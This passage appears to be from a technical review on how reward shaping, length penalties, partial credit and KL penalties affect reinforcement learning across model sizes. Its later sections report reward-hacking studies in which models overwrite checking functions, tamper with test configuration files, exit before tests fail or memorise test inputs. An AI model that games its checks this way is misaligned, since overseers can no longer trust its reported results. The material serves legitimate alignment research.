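A length penalty can act as a hidden abstention reward, much as the per-word penalty favoured refusing in Yao and colleagues' experiments. With r_abs at 0 and a penalty of 0.0001 per token, an answer that takes 1,000 more tokens than abstaining loses an extra 0.1. This raises the confidence needed to answer from 0.5 to 0.55, as an abstention reward of 0.1 would. The increase is largest on hard questions because they take more tokens.

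Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, trained four reasoning models from different families, three with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Some of the questions lacked information needed to answer them, such as a grade-school mathematics problem with one number removed. Before training, the models often identified that information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning.

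The team tried three rewards with GRPO. The first depended only on whether the model answered or abstained correctly. The second also subtracted 0.0001 for each token above a threshold. The third, called SURE, penalized the model for the share of its reasoning that came after it first mentioned missing information.

| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable questions | Tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
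|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy and cost per token | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

All three rewards improved abstention in all four families, including the reward with no length term, so brevity alone cannot explain the improvement. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, which by itself favours more abstention. On the missing-information and similar questions in one test collection, the 4-billion-parameter models abstained correctly 69% of the time before training. The rate rose to 77% with SURE, 84% with the per-token penalty and 85% with the accuracy-only reward. SURE also shortened the reasoning but slightly reduced the number of correct answers.

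The hidden reward for abstaining had a clear effect on only one model. On unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B abstained 87% of the time after training with the penalty per token, compared with 73% after training on accuracy alone. Its accuracy on the answerable versions was 63% with the penalty and 77% without it. In the other three families, abstention rates under the two rewards differed by at most 6 percentage points.

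These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the only larger model came from a different family and had a free allowance of 512 tokens instead of 200. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the allowances after trial runs and concluded that this kind of penalty needs separate tuning for each model family.

### What remains of the visible reasoning

People who check a model's reasoning for mistakes or bad intentions need it to be informative as well as short. Much of the reasoning can be cut with little loss. Chang and colleagues found that about 40% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning came after it had first reached its answer, and this share was similar for right and wrong answers. On MATH500, the first complete answer matched the final one 96% of the time, so the later checking rarely changed the answer.

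An ordinary length penalty does not distinguish this repetition from useful steps. Before Ling and colleagues trained it, a model wrote a separate reasoning section for every problem. Afterward, it wrote one for only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K problems and 162 of 500 MATH500 problems, but still for all 30 AIME 2024 problems. The answer itself can still include some working. In one example, the response shrank from 265 tokens to 54 but still showed both steps of the arithmetic.

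A penalty can also make models respond less to requests for longer reasoning. When Tsvilodub and colleagues told their 4-billion-parameter models that an unanswerable task was very important and called for detailed reasoning, the original models wrote 293 more tokens. Models trained with the per-token penalty added 103, while those trained with SURE added 354.

These measurements show how much a model writes, but not whether the text reflects how it reached its answer. A short derivation may reflect the model's reasoning more accurately than a long one, or it may omit steps that the model still carries out internally. If more capable models can solve more problems without writing out the steps, the same length penalty could leave less of their reasoning to inspect, starting with the tasks that are easiest for them.

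## Partial credit and format rewards in search and tool-using agents

Length penalties matter most when every response in a group is right. Agents that search or plan, by contrast, often fail at nearly every attempt, so a reward for complete success alone gives nearly all attempts a zero. Developers can add partial credit for a nearly right answer or a small reward for the correct format. If small models succeed less often than large ones, they should depend more on these extra rewards.

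On this evidence, sensitivity to reward shaping seems to depend more on how often a model succeeds than on its size. An 8-billion-parameter model learned nothing about travel planning from an all-or-nothing reward, but the same kind of reward worked for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained on worked examples.

### When every attempt gets the same score

Suppose a right answer earns 1, anything else earns 0, and the model is right with probability p. A group of G responses gives no signal if all of them are right or all are wrong. As *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) sets out, the probability of this is

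p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of a right answer | No signal, groups of 5 | No signal, groups of 16 | No signal, groups of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 85% | 28% |
| 5% | 77% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The formula includes the success rate and group size but not the parameter count. A large model on a very hard task can have the same success rate as a small model on an easier one, and larger groups can help either model.

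Groups without a signal are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 59% of the steps of a GRPO run on competition mathematics with groups of eight, and the share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), which used groups of four, the reward for answering was zero at all of several hundred steps when only exact answers earned credit, but averaged 0.23 by step 5 with partial credit for overlapping words. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and a model's performance, but weaker models fail more often anyway, so the correlation does not show that losing the signal makes a model weaker.

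Word overlap, also called token F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. If the reference answer is "James Madison", the answer "Madison" earns 0.67 instead of 0. If the other four attempts in its group earn 0, group normalization gives it an advantage of 2, the same as a fully correct answer would have received in its place.

Partial credit can also change which answer earns the most reward. Suppose a model is choosing between two one-word answers, each with a 50% chance of being right. Under word overlap, naming one earns 0.5 on average, while naming both always earns 0.67. Naming both earns more on average whenever the likelier answer has less than a two-thirds chance of being right, so a less accurate model benefits from hedging more often. Under exact match, naming both earns nothing.

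### Three rewards on a 0.8-billion-parameter model

Jayadas and colleagues used GRPO with groups of five to train Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool. The training questions, from MuSiQue, required two to four linked facts. The team compared three rewards, which were exact match, word overlap, and word overlap with a floor of 0.1 for correctly formatted answers that share no words with the reference. The third reward is based on *ReSearch* (2025). They trained with each reward on three random seeds and tested the models on seven question sets, six of them not used in training.

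The table shows the average share of exactly right answers at each run's best checkpoint within the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Word overlap | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Word overlap with floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The exact-match reward produced the lowest test score with every seed, even though the test counted exact matches. It also had the lowest average when the team scored answers by word overlap or by whether they contained the right answer.

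With only three seeds, exact match could have come last each time by chance. If the three rewards were equally good, one chosen in advance would have a 1 in 27 chance (about 4%) of coming last with every seed, and the chance that any of the three would do so is 11%. Jayadas and colleagues had singled out exact match for testing but had not predicted that it would lose. They also used the test questions to choose the best checkpoints, and only the gap with seed 44 is clearly larger than the error this could introduce. When that seed's runs continued to about step 310, exact match reached 31.8%, slightly ahead of the floored reward at 30.9% and behind plain word overlap at 35.2%. Exact match may therefore be slower to work rather than worse.

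The team attributes this to the missing signal. About 4.6% of attempts were exactly right at the start of training, so by the formula at least 79% of groups would have had no signal under exact match. The share would be higher if the successes were concentrated on a few questions. The team did not record how much rewards varied within groups, but gradients were smallest under exact match with all three seeds, as expected if this explanation is right.

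Much of the benefit of partial credit seems to have come from the model learning to finish its attempts. At the start of training, 62% to 68% of attempts hit the limit of 8,192 tokens, nearly always without a usable answer. By the end, about 1% hit the limit under either word-overlap reward, compared with 10%, 14% and 36% in the three exact-match runs. On test questions that required several facts, the exact-match models failed to finish 23% of the time, compared with 13% for word overlap and 5% for the floor. When they finished after two searches, the exact-match models were right slightly more often (38.6%, compared with 37.8% for word overlap and 34.1% for the floor).

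An exact-match reward gives a finished wrong answer no more than an unfinished one. The floor separates them, and after group normalization even a tiny floor would separate them as strongly as a larger one in groups where no answer earns more than the floor. The floor also makes training curves misleading. At the first checkpoint, the average reward was 0.113 with the floor and 0.045 under exact match, although the models gave nearly the same share of exactly right answers.

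These runs used only one model, so they cannot isolate the effect of size, and starting success rates can vary greatly even between small models. In *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025), a 0.5-billion-parameter model started at 0.6% and reached 32.9%, but only with guidance from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Jayadas and colleagues needed no teacher, but before training they had improved their prompt in two steps that together raised the model's exact matches about elevenfold.

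### Word overlap at 3 and 7 billion parameters

At 7 billion parameters, *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger advantage for word overlap. Its Qwen2.5 model's responses contained the right answer 60.6% of the time after training on word overlap and 39.7% after training on exact match. Almost all of the gap came from two of the three question sets. On the third, HotpotQA, the figures were 65.4% and 62.0%. The researchers appear to have trained only once with each reward. The exact-match reward also gave −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer, so the two rewards differed in more than partial credit.

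*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of answers that were exactly right, averaged over seven question sets.

| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 28.8% | 39.1% |
| Exact match | 29.7% | 42.2% |
| Word overlap with action penalties | 32.1% | 42.9% |

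At both sizes, the models rewarded for word overlap came to answer far fewer questions, while their accuracy on the questions they still answered stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues then subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model did not search and another 0.1 if it did not answer. With these penalties, the models kept answering, and those rewarded for word overlap did better than those rewarded for exact match.

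Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a missing answer earning zero, the same as a wrong one. That can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also gave zero for both. An answer could never score lower than a missing one, so the reward did not favour leaving answers out, and the collapse was a failure of training. Xu and colleagues did not try the penalties with exact match, so the last two rows of the table do not show which way of scoring answers is better when both include the penalties.

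Adding the penalties raised accuracy by almost the same amount at both model sizes, 3.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 3.8 at 7 billion. This is one of the few cases in which researchers changed the weight of an auxiliary term in the same way at two sizes.

Jayadas and colleagues conclude that model scale does not explain the conflicting results on word-overlap rewards. These rewards did better at 0.8 billion parameters and in one experiment at 7 billion, but worse at 3 billion and in another experiment at 7 billion. They did worse only where the model stopped answering. Format rewards do not explain the difference either, because Jayadas and colleagues' own model kept answering when trained with a plain word-overlap reward and no format reward. They leave open what causes a model to stop answering.

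Training length is one possible explanation. Xu and colleagues describe the first 250 steps of their word-overlap run as stable, while Jayadas and colleagues report results only up to steps 180, 230 and 312 for their three seeds. In Song and colleagues' experiment, a response in the wrong format lost 2 points, and the format included a final answer between tags, so the model was penalized for not answering. The algorithms also differed, but GRPO probably did not protect the 0.8-billion-parameter model, because Xu and colleagues, who used PPO for this comparison, found GRPO even less stable in their setting.

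Papers disagree even on how the choice of reward affects answer length. Xu and colleagues found longer answers with a word-overlap reward, averaging 2.85 words against 2.42, as expected if that reward encourages hedging. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that an exact-match reward led to very long answers meant to include the right one somewhere. That strategy works only if the grader accepts extra words, and Song and colleagues saw it when they used such a grader.

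### Travel planning from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

The strongest evidence that small models need partial credit comes from TravelPlanner, a test in which a model uses tools to find flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. The itinerary must satisfy the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice.

*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on this task using GRPO. The dense reward gave credit for the share of requirements met, for meeting every requirement in a category, and for complete success. The category reward left out the credit for individual requirements, and the sparse reward gave credit only for complete success. A staged reward moved from dense to sparse during training. The table shows the share of fully successful plans,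 averaged over five runs.

| Reward | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Category | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Sparse | 0% | 44.3% |
| Staged | 27.1% | 47.0% |

All five runs of the smaller model collapsed under the sparse reward, and three of five collapsed under the category reward. The larger model's results did not differ significantly between rewards. Zhu and colleagues point out that a perfect plan earns the most under every reward, so the rewards differ in how well a model can learn from them. With the dense reward and longer training, the two models peaked at almost the same level, 56.4% and 56.9%.

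The models also differed before training. The 8-billion-parameter model delivered no plans on the test, while the 32-billion-parameter model delivered plans for 42% of the requests and fully succeeded on 0.6%. At that rate, about one in twenty groups of eight attempts would contain a success, which is a weak signal but more than the smaller model had.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, removed most of this obstacle by first fine-tuning models on successful examples, much as examples of abstention helped models that never abstained on their own. They used 1,198 examples from a larger model to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then trained these models using GRPO with four similar rewards.

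| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | **62.8%** |
| Category | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | **34.9%** | **49.9%** | 57.0% |

The staged reward worked best at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but worst at 7 billion, where the dense reward worked best. Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models need staged guidance and that larger ones can use detailed feedback directly.

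Their figures offer little evidence that small models are more sensitive to the reward's design. The gap between the best and worst rewards was 4.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 5.8 at 7 billion. The sparse reward, which had failed completely on Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, came within 1.1 points of the best result on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two experiments used different model generations and amounts of training data, but the most obvious reason for the difference is the smaller model's higher starting success rate.

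The ranking may not be reliable. With 1,000 test requests, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and Wu and colleagues appear to have run each setting once. Zhu and colleagues also found the opposite for the staged reward, which did worse than the dense one on their smaller model and slightly better on their larger one.

Wu and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training requests while keeping the same 3-billion-parameter model size and staged reward. The model succeeded on 49.9% of test requests after training on a mix of difficulties, but on only 25.9% after training on hard requests alone. They attribute the drop to the rarity of successful attempts. The success rate during training can therefore have a large effect even when model size is fixed.

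Training with the dense reward lowered the largest model's accuracy on factual questions unrelated to travel. Across seven sets of these questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 41.9% to 36.7%, while training with the category reward instead raised it to 42.9%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the dense reward raised accuracy from 11.5% to 24.3%. A developer who looked only at travel plans would choose the dense reward for the larger model and miss the drop in factual accuracy.

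### Algorithms that change places

Changing the algorithm affected the smallest travel-planning model more than changing the reward did. Wu and colleagues compared GRPO with DAPO, which discards groups whose rewards are all the same, and ARPO, which starts extra attempts from points where the model is uncertain.

| Algorithm | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.1% | 48.2% | 62.8% |
| DAPO | 36.9% | 45.6% | 58.4% |
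| ARPO | 37.5% | 47.5% | 58.3% |

The two more elaborate algorithms beat GRPO by about 7 points at 1.5 billion parameters but trailed it by more than 4 at 7 billion. However, the two smaller models trained with the category reward and the largest with the dense one, so the difference in reward could explain the reversal. The effect of size also depended on the algorithm when Yao and colleagues compared DAPO and RLOO under a refusal reward.

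In Li's comparison on grade-school mathematics, the ranking of training methods changed with model size. A form of GRPO ranked in the middle at 0.5 billion parameters but first at 1.5 billion, where it scored 58.0%, against 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 38.7% for SimPO. At 7 billion, SimPO came first and supervised fine-tuning came last of the five methods tested, at 76.4%, less than a point above the untrained model. The comparison covers training methods, not reward terms, so it is only indirect evidence about reward sensitivity.

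Much of the reversal again comes from strict grading of the answer's format. At 7 billion parameters, more lenient grading lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises that of supervised fine-tuning by 3.9, leaving them almost level at 80.9% and 80.3%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the choice of grading changes scores by less than 1.4 points, so SimPO remains far behind. With lenient grading, SimPO catches up with supervised fine-tuning as the models grow but does not clearly overtake it. The spread between methods also depends on the task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods Li tested finished within 0.54 points of one another on harder competition problems, compared with 19.3 points on the grade-school problems.

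## Flawed rewards and KL penalties as policies grow

The strict format check that distorted Li's comparison is a small example of a proxy reward, a measurable reward that training uses in place of what the designers want. If larger policies are better at hacking such rewards, a reward that is safe for a small model could fail on a large one.

Experiments give conflicting results on whether larger policies exploit flawed rewards more. A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited errors in a learned reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Hacking rose steeply with size on programming problems with faulty tests, but fell in other settings. Much of the conflict may be explained by how hard the flaw is to find and how often the model can succeed without exploiting it. There is less evidence on whether a KL penalty restrains policies of all sizes equally, because few experiments vary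 its weight at more than one size.

### Over-optimization at 1.2 and 6 billion parameters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a policy's real quality changes as training raises its proxy reward. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth because human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, trained policies against a proxy with PPO, and scored the policies with the gold model. Most runs had no KL penalty.

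At first both scores rose. Then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is over-optimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting version, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted numbers. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak comes at a KL of about 55, with a gain of 1.5. At a KL of about 400 the whole gain has disappeared.

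The size of the reward model had a large effect on this curve. Larger reward models gave nearly the same α but a smaller β. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 would double the best gain and move the peak from a KL of 55 to about 400.

The size of the policy mattered much less. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the proxy's errors, was also nearly the same. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

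After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had moved less from its starting point, though they had expected it to over-optimize sooner. One explanation they offer is that this kind of training mostly reweights responses the starting policy already gives, so extra size only improves the starting point.

The comparison includes only two policy sizes, so it could easily miss a trend. Gao and colleagues also advise caution in extrapolating, because none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

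Larger policies also gained less from RLHF in experiments with policies of up to 200 billion parameters. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of several sizes against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. With a 200-billion-parameter reward model, the gain also shrank as the policy grew.

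The largest policy may have gained less for reasons other than more exploitation. It may have had fewer mistakes left to correct, or the reward model may have been too inaccurate to improve it, which Hou and colleagues consider likely. They did not compare proxy and true rewards across policy sizes, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The KL penalty at different sizes

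How far a KL penalty lets a policy move depends on how fast the reward rises along the way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported that reward grew roughly in proportion to d during training. When policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model, their lines were roughly parallel. If the reward rises by a for each unit of d, and the KL penalty has weight w, training maximizes

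a·d − w·d²

which peaks at d = a/(2w). With a = 0.4 and w = 0.02, the policy stops at d = 10, or a KL of 100. Parallel lines mean that a is the same for every size, so the same weight should stop every policy at the same KL. The two policies that Gao and colleagues compared also did best at nearly the same KL. Together, these results suggest that a KL weight tuned on a small policy would suit a larger one trained against the same reward model.

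This prediction assumes that training continues until reward and penalty balance. It is also sensitive to the slope, since a policy whose reward rose half as fast would stop at a quarter of the KL.

Gao and colleagues varied the KL weight only for the 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The penalty acted like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but the gold score at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

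In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) varied both the KL weight and model size, and found that the penalty restrained small models less. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven KL weights and three methods that learn from fixed pairs of responses, including DPO. Under the same weights, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the others and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimization, and hardly over-optimized at all under IPO, one of the three methods.

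The two papers may conflict less than they seem. DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, because they treat the change in a response's probability as its reward. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to over-optimize. These methods also never sample from the policy during training, so the KL penalty does not act directly on the policy's own responses as it does in PPO.

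Smaller models also relied more on length, an easy feature to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well a response's length alone predicted how much training had changed its probability. Length was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it was a better predictor when the KL penalty was stronger. The researchers hypothesize that a model learns simple features first when its capacity is limited or the penalty keeps it close to its starting point. A strict penalty may therefore leave a model with only the simplest features of its training data.

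The best KL weight also depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) lowered the weight with reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. Overall performance dropped sharply with the smaller one, but the larger one still worked at low weights and gave better results there. A developer who enlarges the policy and the reward model together could therefore find that a lower weight works best and wrongly attribute this to the policy's size.

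Some tests can fail to show the damage. In the same experiments, scores on AlpacaEval 2 were highest at the lowest KL weight, while scores on grade-school mathematics fell. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 as its judge, and the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the test probably shared some of the reward models' errors.

How far a policy moves from its starting model also depends on the algorithm. When Hou and colleagues trained 9-billion-parameter policies, GRPO moved them considerably further than PPO did, with similar test results. The KL penalty can also fail altogether for abstention, as it did at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in Che and colleagues' experiments.

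### Where capability increased hacking

Some of the best-known evidence that larger policies hack their rewards more comes from outside language modeling. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the policy networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of these the fall was sudden.

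In one case the network controlled cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations. Tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed this behavior.

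The type of flaw seems to have mattered. Four of the nine rewards measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and true reward fell as policy size increased for only one of these. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured it in too small an area, and true reward fell for four of them. These numbers are small, and three of the four sudden drops came from the traffic simulator.

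A flawed reward can even work better with a more capable policy. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. (Some networks did find a bug that froze the plane at the start, where nothing could hit it.)

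Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report the clearest rise in reward hacking with language model size in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 coding models on programming problems, with the share of tests a program passed as the reward. The tests had three deliberate flaws. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any answer, exit before a test could fail, or tamper with a configuration file that the testing software reads. A program counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of a complete set.

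By the end of training, the hack rate was 8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold. They list a 32-billion-parameter model in their setup but report no hack rate for it, so it is unknown whether the rise continues beyond 14 billion.

The gap in hack rate between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models may partly reflect instruction tuning. The 7-billion-parameter results match those the paper gives for a base model, while the 14-billion-parameter results match the instruction-tuned model from its main experiments. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen had a hack rate above 48%, so the gap between two instruction-tuned models would be smaller. Instruction tuning does not explain the low rate at 1.5 billion parameters as easily.

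The 14-billion-parameter model first learned to solve the problems properly. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12% as hacking replaced proper solutions. Its hack rate did not stay above 25% until about step 164. All the models had the same training budget, so the smallest one may have needed more training to find the flaws, rather than being unable to exploit them.

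### Where stronger models had smaller gaps

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents. They set 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but hidden tests checked them in combination, as a real user would need them. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

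All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The difference between the visible and hidden pass rates, which the researchers call the reward hacking gap, was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but it did not disappear in the strongest ones. Agents running in Claude Code, for example, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies tested.

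This gap reflects programming ability as well as exploitation. One agent clearly cheated: its 2,900-line "compiler" was a lookup table of memorized test inputs. But a weak model that writes each feature honestly and can't make them work together also has a large gap. Part of the advantage of stronger models could therefore be better programming.

*SpecBench* also tested finished models. The agents revised their code in response to test results, but their parameters did not change, so nothing reinforced an exploit from one task to the next. The 14-billion-parameter model that Beigi and colleagues trained went through a period of mostly honest solutions before hacking became dominant, and a test during that period would have missed the problem.

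### Finding the flaw and needing it

As with abstention, training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy samples it. A larger model that knows more about testing software may try such exploits more often.

How strongly GRPO then reinforces the exploit depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose one of eight responses exploits the flaw, and that exploits and honest solutions both earn a reward of 1 while failures earn 0.

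| Honest solutions among the other seven | Advantage of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0 |

A model that usually solves the task as intended has little incentive to learn the exploit. Greater size can therefore increase or reduce exploitation, because it can make exploits easier to find and intended solutions more common. Which effect is stronger depends on the task and the flaw in the reward.

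Most of the evidence fits this account.

| Experiment | What exploiting the flaw required | Trend with size or capability |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Refusing to answer | Less hacking, from 43% to 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Building features that work only separately | Smaller gap |
| Pan and colleagues | An unusual strategy, such as blocking the ramp | True reward fell in five of nine cases |
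| Beigi and colleagues | A trick involving the testing software | More hacking, from 8% to 65% |

Any model can refuse a question, so small models easily found that exploit, while larger models had better alternatives. Exploiting testing software requires specialized knowledge, which a model with 1.5 billion parameters may lack.

Experiments that vary task difficulty while keeping the model the same also support the account. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games where they could cheat. Most cheated more as the games became harder. Longer tasks had a similar effect in *SpecBench*. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 percentage points, though program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

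Experiments with a number puzzle show that whether a model exploits a flawed reward depends heavily on whether it finds the flaw. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to combine given numbers into a target using arithmetic. The models wrote their solutions into one file and could also edit the file that checked those solutions. When eight models trained on this task with GRPO, only two learned to cheat, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The other six got better at the puzzle.

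The researchers then took the models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions contained cheating, typically after o4-mini had failed to find a real answer. After this training, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated more than 96% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, but size alone does not seem to explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

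Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on only 2,000 solutions, 5% of which contained cheating, and its cheating rate later reached about 80%. It saw fewer cheating examples than before (100 instead of about 190), but they made up a larger share of the data. Its earlier low rate therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on what a model of its size can exploit.

How a model cheats can also depend on its abilities. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that cheated without seeing any examples changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The 7-billion-parameter model that had seen examples rewrote the checking function to accept everything.

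A model that can succeed honestly may still learn to hack. The 14-billion-parameter coding model passed nearly half of the complete tests before it started hacking. An exploit that always works earns more reward than an honest method that works half the time, so honest success may have to be close to certain before the exploit loses its advantage. No experiment here varied both model size and how hard the flaw was to exploit, so this account is an interpretation of studies that differ in many other ways.

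### How long the effects of training last

A model's sensitivity to a reward is separate from how long the resulting change in behaviour lasts. A model could respond strongly to a reward and then lose the new behaviour as soon as it trains on something else. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining and that larger models do so more readily.

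Their theoretical argument depends on the amount of data. When a model trains on a small new dataset, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen roughly 1,000 times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. This ratio doesn't include the number of parameters, so the claim about model size rests on experiments.

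In those experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on safe conversations, then on a small number of unsafe ones. The larger the model, the faster its safety score fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. The same happened when they used positive and negative film reviews.

A larger model may learn faster from any examples, including unsafe ones, which would produce the same steep fall without any pull towards pretraining. Another of their measurements shows no clear effect of size. They saved versions of a model during fine-tuning, then compared how hard it was to train a later version to imitate an earlier one and the reverse. Returning to the earlier version was always easier. The difference was greater for Llama2-7B in five of nine comparisons and for Llama2-13B in the other four. The paper leaves measuring whether the effect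 grows with the number of parameters to future work.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, later found signs of the same pull in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and showed that it depends on the training examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless instructions. When they chose the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the model most, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2% to 18%. With medium-gradient examples, it rose only to 6%. The large-gradient examples also left the model's output closer to that of the pretrained model. Many of these examples had very short answers, while the model usually gives long ones, so part of this movement may be a change of style. They did not test whether the pull grows with model size.

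All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the closest evidence comes from Beigi and colleagues, who switched the reward to the complete tests after their 14-billion-parameter model had begun to hack. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3% within 80 steps. When they restored the faulty tests, the rate climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Throughout the 80 steps of accurate rewards, the model could still explain how to exploit the tests when asked, so the correct reward had changed its behavior without removing what it had learned about the flaws. They did not repeat this experiment at other model sizes.

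## Setting safety-relevant reward terms in frontier models

Frontier training runs cost too much to repeat for every candidate weight, so a developer would like to tune the abstention, refusal and length terms on a small model and reuse the weights on a large one. For abstention, evidence from models of up to 70 billion parameters suggests that the threshold a weight sets carries over better than the abstention rate it produced on the small model.

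### When a weight carries over

If a weight produced the right behaviour in a small model, a developer can expect the same from a large one only by assuming that both models start with the same behaviour and learn at about the same speed, and that the weight sets the same threshold and the grader is equally accurate for both. Any of these assumptions can be wrong.

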